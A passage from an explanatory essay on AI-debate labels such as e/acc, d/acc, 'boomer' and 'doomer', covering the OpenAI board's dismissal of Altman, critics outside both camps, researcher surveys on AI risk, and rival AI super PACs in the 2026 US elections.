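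His answer was "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Instead of speeding up everything, people should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. He gave examples in four areas:

- **Physical infrastructure:** supplies and communications that survive a war.
- **Biology:** cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local factories can make quickly.
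- **Computer security:** safer operating systems and cryptography.
- **Information:** tools such as Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts when users who usually disagree both approve it.

Buterin also had a good counterexample to the claim that societies adapt best when left alone. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol, and he credited this kind of "intentional action" rather than any "techno-capital machine". He was also unhappy with the doomers' institutions, such as OpenAI's board, which had given five people great power that they could use in secret. He wanted a way to reduce risk that didn't depend on trusting a small group.

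It is difficult to decide which technologies count as defensive. Buterin admitted that the sorting would be imperfect, and AI is a particularly hard case, since a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Still, 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, noted that his essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from their opponents. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited it with combining "many ideas often thought to be in tension". D/acc took its suffix from e/acc and its central principle from effective altruists, who already called it differential technology development.

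### A name to wear and a name to be given

People choose to call themselves e/acc. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* looks for reasons not to adopt the label and reports, "I've found none so far." Others added it to their social-media profiles, and so many variants appeared that one Twitter user asked for the names of ten. Another user, quoted by Studio Dirt, described these labels as "pronouns for tech people".

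A journalist can check whether someone publicly identifies as an effective accelerationist by looking for the tag in their profile. The tag is weaker evidence that the person accepts the doctrine. The Turing Church writer liked e/acc's radical libertarianism but said he was more moderate in practice, and many people may have liked the joke without reading the notes.

"Boomer", by contrast, is a label that journalists nearly always apply to someone else. The only clear exception that is easy to find is Hao's researcher, who "identified as a boomer", but those are her words and he may simply have accepted a term she offered him. "Doomer" also began as an insult, but Shear was willing to use it of himself, and Hao says many others do the same. Optimists have had less need to adopt the journalists' label because "e/acc" and "techno-optimist" were already available and more flattering.

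### e/acc in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence with a clear date about the movement's recent standing, and much of it concerns accelerationists in general, meaning anyone who wants AI to develop faster. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, sets the doomers against "a competing camp of AI accelerationists". AFP used the same broad word in its September 2026 guide. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a 2023 podcast about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The firm evidently still stands by the manifesto, but the reissue is little evidence of how many people still call themselves e/acc.

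The people building AI seem to have other reasons for continuing. In June 2026, Qureshi (2026) interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about them. According to a summary, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, many researchers expect cures for all diseases and a life of leisure if things go right, and think this justifies near-term harm. Some want a financial stake in case AI upends the economy. Many also believe that someone will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, whatever they do. This resembles e/acc's sense of inevitability, but these researchers want to be at the frontier so that they can steer the outcome, while Verdon and bayeslord would leave it to the market.

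## Where the two-camp picture fails and where it holds

Critics say the two-camp picture may be wrong about the OpenAI crisis, leaves out people who belong to neither camp, separates hopes and fears that many people hold together, and uses labels that can be insulting. The best evidence for it comes from American politics, where two well-funded lobbies fought each other over AI regulation in 2026.

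### Why the board dismissed Altman

Because OpenAI's board said so little about why it dismissed Sam Altman, the rift between boomers and doomers became the usual explanation. Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) reported that the reasons were "thought to be related" to the directors' worries about AI risk. In September 2026 the AFP guide on eNCA still described the dismissal as a coup led by "safety-focused colleagues".

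The board itself said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board's statement was accurate and that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

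The review is strong evidence against the rift story, but it isn't neutral. A committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned it, and the company released only a summary while announcing its full confidence in Altman. A finding that the old board had acted over safety would have been awkward for both the new board and the company.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, had no such reason to protect the company, and she agrees with the review on the main point. Fortune (2024) reports that she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board. She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She gave a similar account in video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay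 and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denied being dishonest.

Ilya Sutskever had gone further in private. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, as he confirms in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025. He thought the directors should fire Altman, and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

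But several of the alleged lies were about safety. Sutskever's memo included an episode involving the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified about what appears to be the same episode. She said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever got his information from Murati, so the two accounts are not independent. He admitted he hadn't checked it with the lawyer concerned and didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

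Other reporting connects trust with safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, includes a complaint that Altman misstated what a joint safety board had approved. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article adapted from Karen Hao's book, in which Sutskever tells three directors that Altman is not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

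That remark is the best support for the rift story. Sutskever might have tolerated an untrustworthy chief executive for longer if he had thought of AGI as an ordinary product. But a director with no opinion about human extinction could also object to being misled about safety checks. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without communication with it, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Someone in either camp could have made that complaint too.

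The people who removed Altman were also less united than the rift story suggests. Sutskever testified that he had once supported removing Toner from the board and had found it strange when she published an article praising Anthropic that October. The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but he recalled that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, yet she wanted Altman to stay. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat on the new board.

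The merger talks suggest that some directors were comfortable with the more worried company. Still, the evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it distrusted him, and his accusers say he was dishonest about safety, among other things. The jury's rejection of Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) didn't settle whether they were right, because the suit was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business.

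### Critics who belong to neither camp

Gina Helfrich, whose article helped spread the phrase "AI boomers", sided with neither camp. She thought the AGI both camps were waiting for was nowhere close, and she called existential risk "largely a bugbear and a distraction". She wanted regulators to deal with existing harms, such as biased models, the water and energy that models use, and the psychological damage to gig workers who clean up their output.

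The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar complaint in The Economist, the magazine that had popularised the labels. *The Singularity is Nigh!* compares the two sides to sects that split from a single religion, and traces both to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Farrell concedes that many people worried about AI risk recognise other problems too, but he thinks the quarrel gets nearly all the attention. His example is the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where the main event covered existential risk and AI's transformative promise, and a side event called the AI Fringe covered other questions.

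In Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, the novelist Cory Doctorow writes that on a graph of all the positions people take on AI, doomers and accelerationists are "effectively standing on the same spot". He says both assume that a program for predicting the next word will turn into a superior being given enough data and computing power, which he compares to expecting faster and faster horses to produce a locomotive. He also cites the writer Molly White, who argues that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence is convenient for the companies that profit from AI. Doctorow doesn't oppose the technology itself, and he praises a project that used a language model to sort through the case files of wrongfully convicted prisoners.

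Helfrich, Farrell and Doctorow all wrote in late 2023, and their forecasts have held up poorly. AI models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about whether this amounts to AGI, but Helfrich's "nowhere close" is much harder to defend now, and the models Doctorow compared to horses have improved much faster than he expected.

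The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the forecast. A biased hiring system harms applicants whether AGI is two years away or fifty. If powerful AI is close, who controls it is a more urgent question, so White's point about power may be stronger now than it was in 2023.

Whether both camps share a premise also depends on who counts as a boomer. Hao's factions share it, but LeCun, whom The Economist placed on the boomers' side, does not. Doctorow was writing about effective accelerationists, and his argument fits them better than it fits optimists in general.

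Some writers have tried to make room for the missing people by adding more camps. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed three in an essay for The New York Times, reposted as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* in October 2023, about six weeks before The Economist's article. Their factions are:

- **Doomsayers**, who fear that AI could wipe out or enslave humanity.
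- **Reformers**, who worry about present harms such as racist policing tools, sexist hiring systems and traumatic, badly paid work for contractors in Kenya.
- **Warriors**, who talk about national security and competition with China, some from real concern and others for money.

Schneier and Sanders mostly side with the reformers, though they think society can work on more than one problem at a time. They treat the doomsayers' fears as a matter for the distant future. A commenter called Medo objected that this was out of date, because many forecasters already expected human-level AI within ten years. For them the danger was urgent, and they could worry about it without any special concern for distant generations.

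Schneier and Sanders's three factions cover the people Helfrich speaks for, but have no obvious place for someone who is simply hopeful about AI. Reid Hoffman's four groups (doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers) include two kinds of optimist, but no group mainly concerned with bias, surveillance or the power of large companies. Each scheme makes the finest distinctions among the people who most interest its makers. Hoffman invests in AI, while Schneier and Sanders want a publicly run alternative to corporate AI.

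### Hope and fear in the same person

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024) argues in *What the AI debate is really about* that the usual labels are wrong about both sides. He says few people who raise safety concerns believe humanity is doomed, and he compares them to people who want rules for power stations, whom nobody calls "electricity doomers". They think a powerful technology could do terrible damage if people are careless with it, but they can still want it very much.

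Yglesias thinks most of the optimists don't expect superintelligence. He calls them "normalizers" because they treat AI like crypto, social media or any other Silicon Valley product. Some are excited about start-ups and others worry about monopolies, but they would have the same arguments about any technology. This nearly contradicts Doctorow's claim that both sides believe in superintelligence. The two views are compatible only if Doctorow is describing the committed accelerationists and Yglesias the much larger group that finds the doomers unconvincing.

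Surveys suggest that mixed views are common among researchers. In January 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. For one question, respondents assumed that machines could eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

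About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A researcher who thinks AI will probably go well but sees a 5% chance of disaster could be called either a boomer or a doomer.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part in the survey, and people are not good at telling a 5% chance of something unprecedented from a 1% chance. The answers also date from late 2023, before most of the progress that has made AGI seem close. They are good evidence of what researchers thought when "boomer" and "doomer" became popular, but not of what they think now.

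A smaller survey gives the two-camp picture some support. Severin Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The groups differed on how much catastrophic risk matters, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about the ideas used in safety research.

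But 78% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two clusters can't be doomers and people who dismiss the danger. The clusters disagreed about what kind of thing AI is, and someone who sees it as a controllable tool could be excited by it, bored by it or worried about who controls it. The survey also had only 111 participants, too few to show how AI experts as a whole divide.

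### Are the words insults?

The main complaint about "doomer" is that it turns an estimate into an identity. Someone who reads an argument and concludes that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe can change that number when new evidence arrives, but once they have become a doomer, changing their mind means leaving a side. In his essay "Keep Your Identity Small", the investor Paul Graham made the general point that people can't argue fruitfully about something that is part of who they are.

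The word "doomer" is also vague. Some people use it only for those who think disaster is very likely, say above 80%, while others use it for anyone who thinks the risk is worth worrying about. A critic can therefore answer the most extreme doomers and appear to have answered all of them. The original Doomer was a cartoon of a depressed young man, so the word also suggests that the fear comes from mood rather than argument.

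People who keep using "doomer" reply that a political movement needs a short name, and that this one hasn't agreed on a better one. "AI safety" also covers work on bias and on making chatbots polite. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is precise, but hardly anyone outside his circle uses it. "AI pessimist" is more neutral, but it doesn't fit someone who expects AI to go well and wants to guard against the small chance that it won't.

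This is a reasonable defence of having a label, but not this one. Journalists can usually say what a person thinks in a few more words, such as "who wants a pause" or "who fears extinction", and readers learn more from these than from the label.

"Boomer" seems less insulting than "doomer". It can remind people of "OK boomer", but people usually associate it with growth and prosperity, and it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the person's mind. Yudkowsky had wanted an equally respectful counterpart to "doomer", and "boomer" is probably slightly more respectful.

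### Two lobbies in the 2026 elections

Still, AFP judged in a September 2026 guide that the debate had "hardened into warring camps", adding "and a cautious middle" in the same sentence. But the camps were easy to see in that year's American elections, where both sides worked through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

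The larger network, Leading the Future, opposes state regulation of AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm that aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. However, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, attributes much of the network's funding to an executive at OpenAI or investors in the company, not to OpenAI itself. The rival network, Public First, supports regulation. Anthropic announced a $20m donation to Public First's advocacy group in February 2026.

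The two networks spent $50.7m in the primaries, including $21.3m for and against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June, but said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4m on those races and reported $34m in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported still lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's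 anti-regulatory efforts".

These sums show that the conflict over regulation is real and its sides are organised. They are much weaker evidence of what the donors believe about AI. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous might still oppose state laws because fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, a federal law would be better or regulation would reduce profits. On the other side, strict rules can suit a leading company whether or not it fears a catastrophe.

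OpenAI is the clearest case of leaders' statements and the money around their companies pointing in different directions. In October, a month after Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, a network funded largely by people with a stake in OpenAI was still opposing the network that Anthropic supported. Altman doesn't control what every investor or colleague does with their money, and he may not have been sincere. Either way, sorting the two men by their statements would put them in the same camp, even though the money around their companies was on opposite sides.

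The two-camp picture therefore works best for fights over particular laws, where people who disagree about almost everything else have to either support or oppose a bill. Bores faced two organised sides, regardless of what their donors expected from AI.
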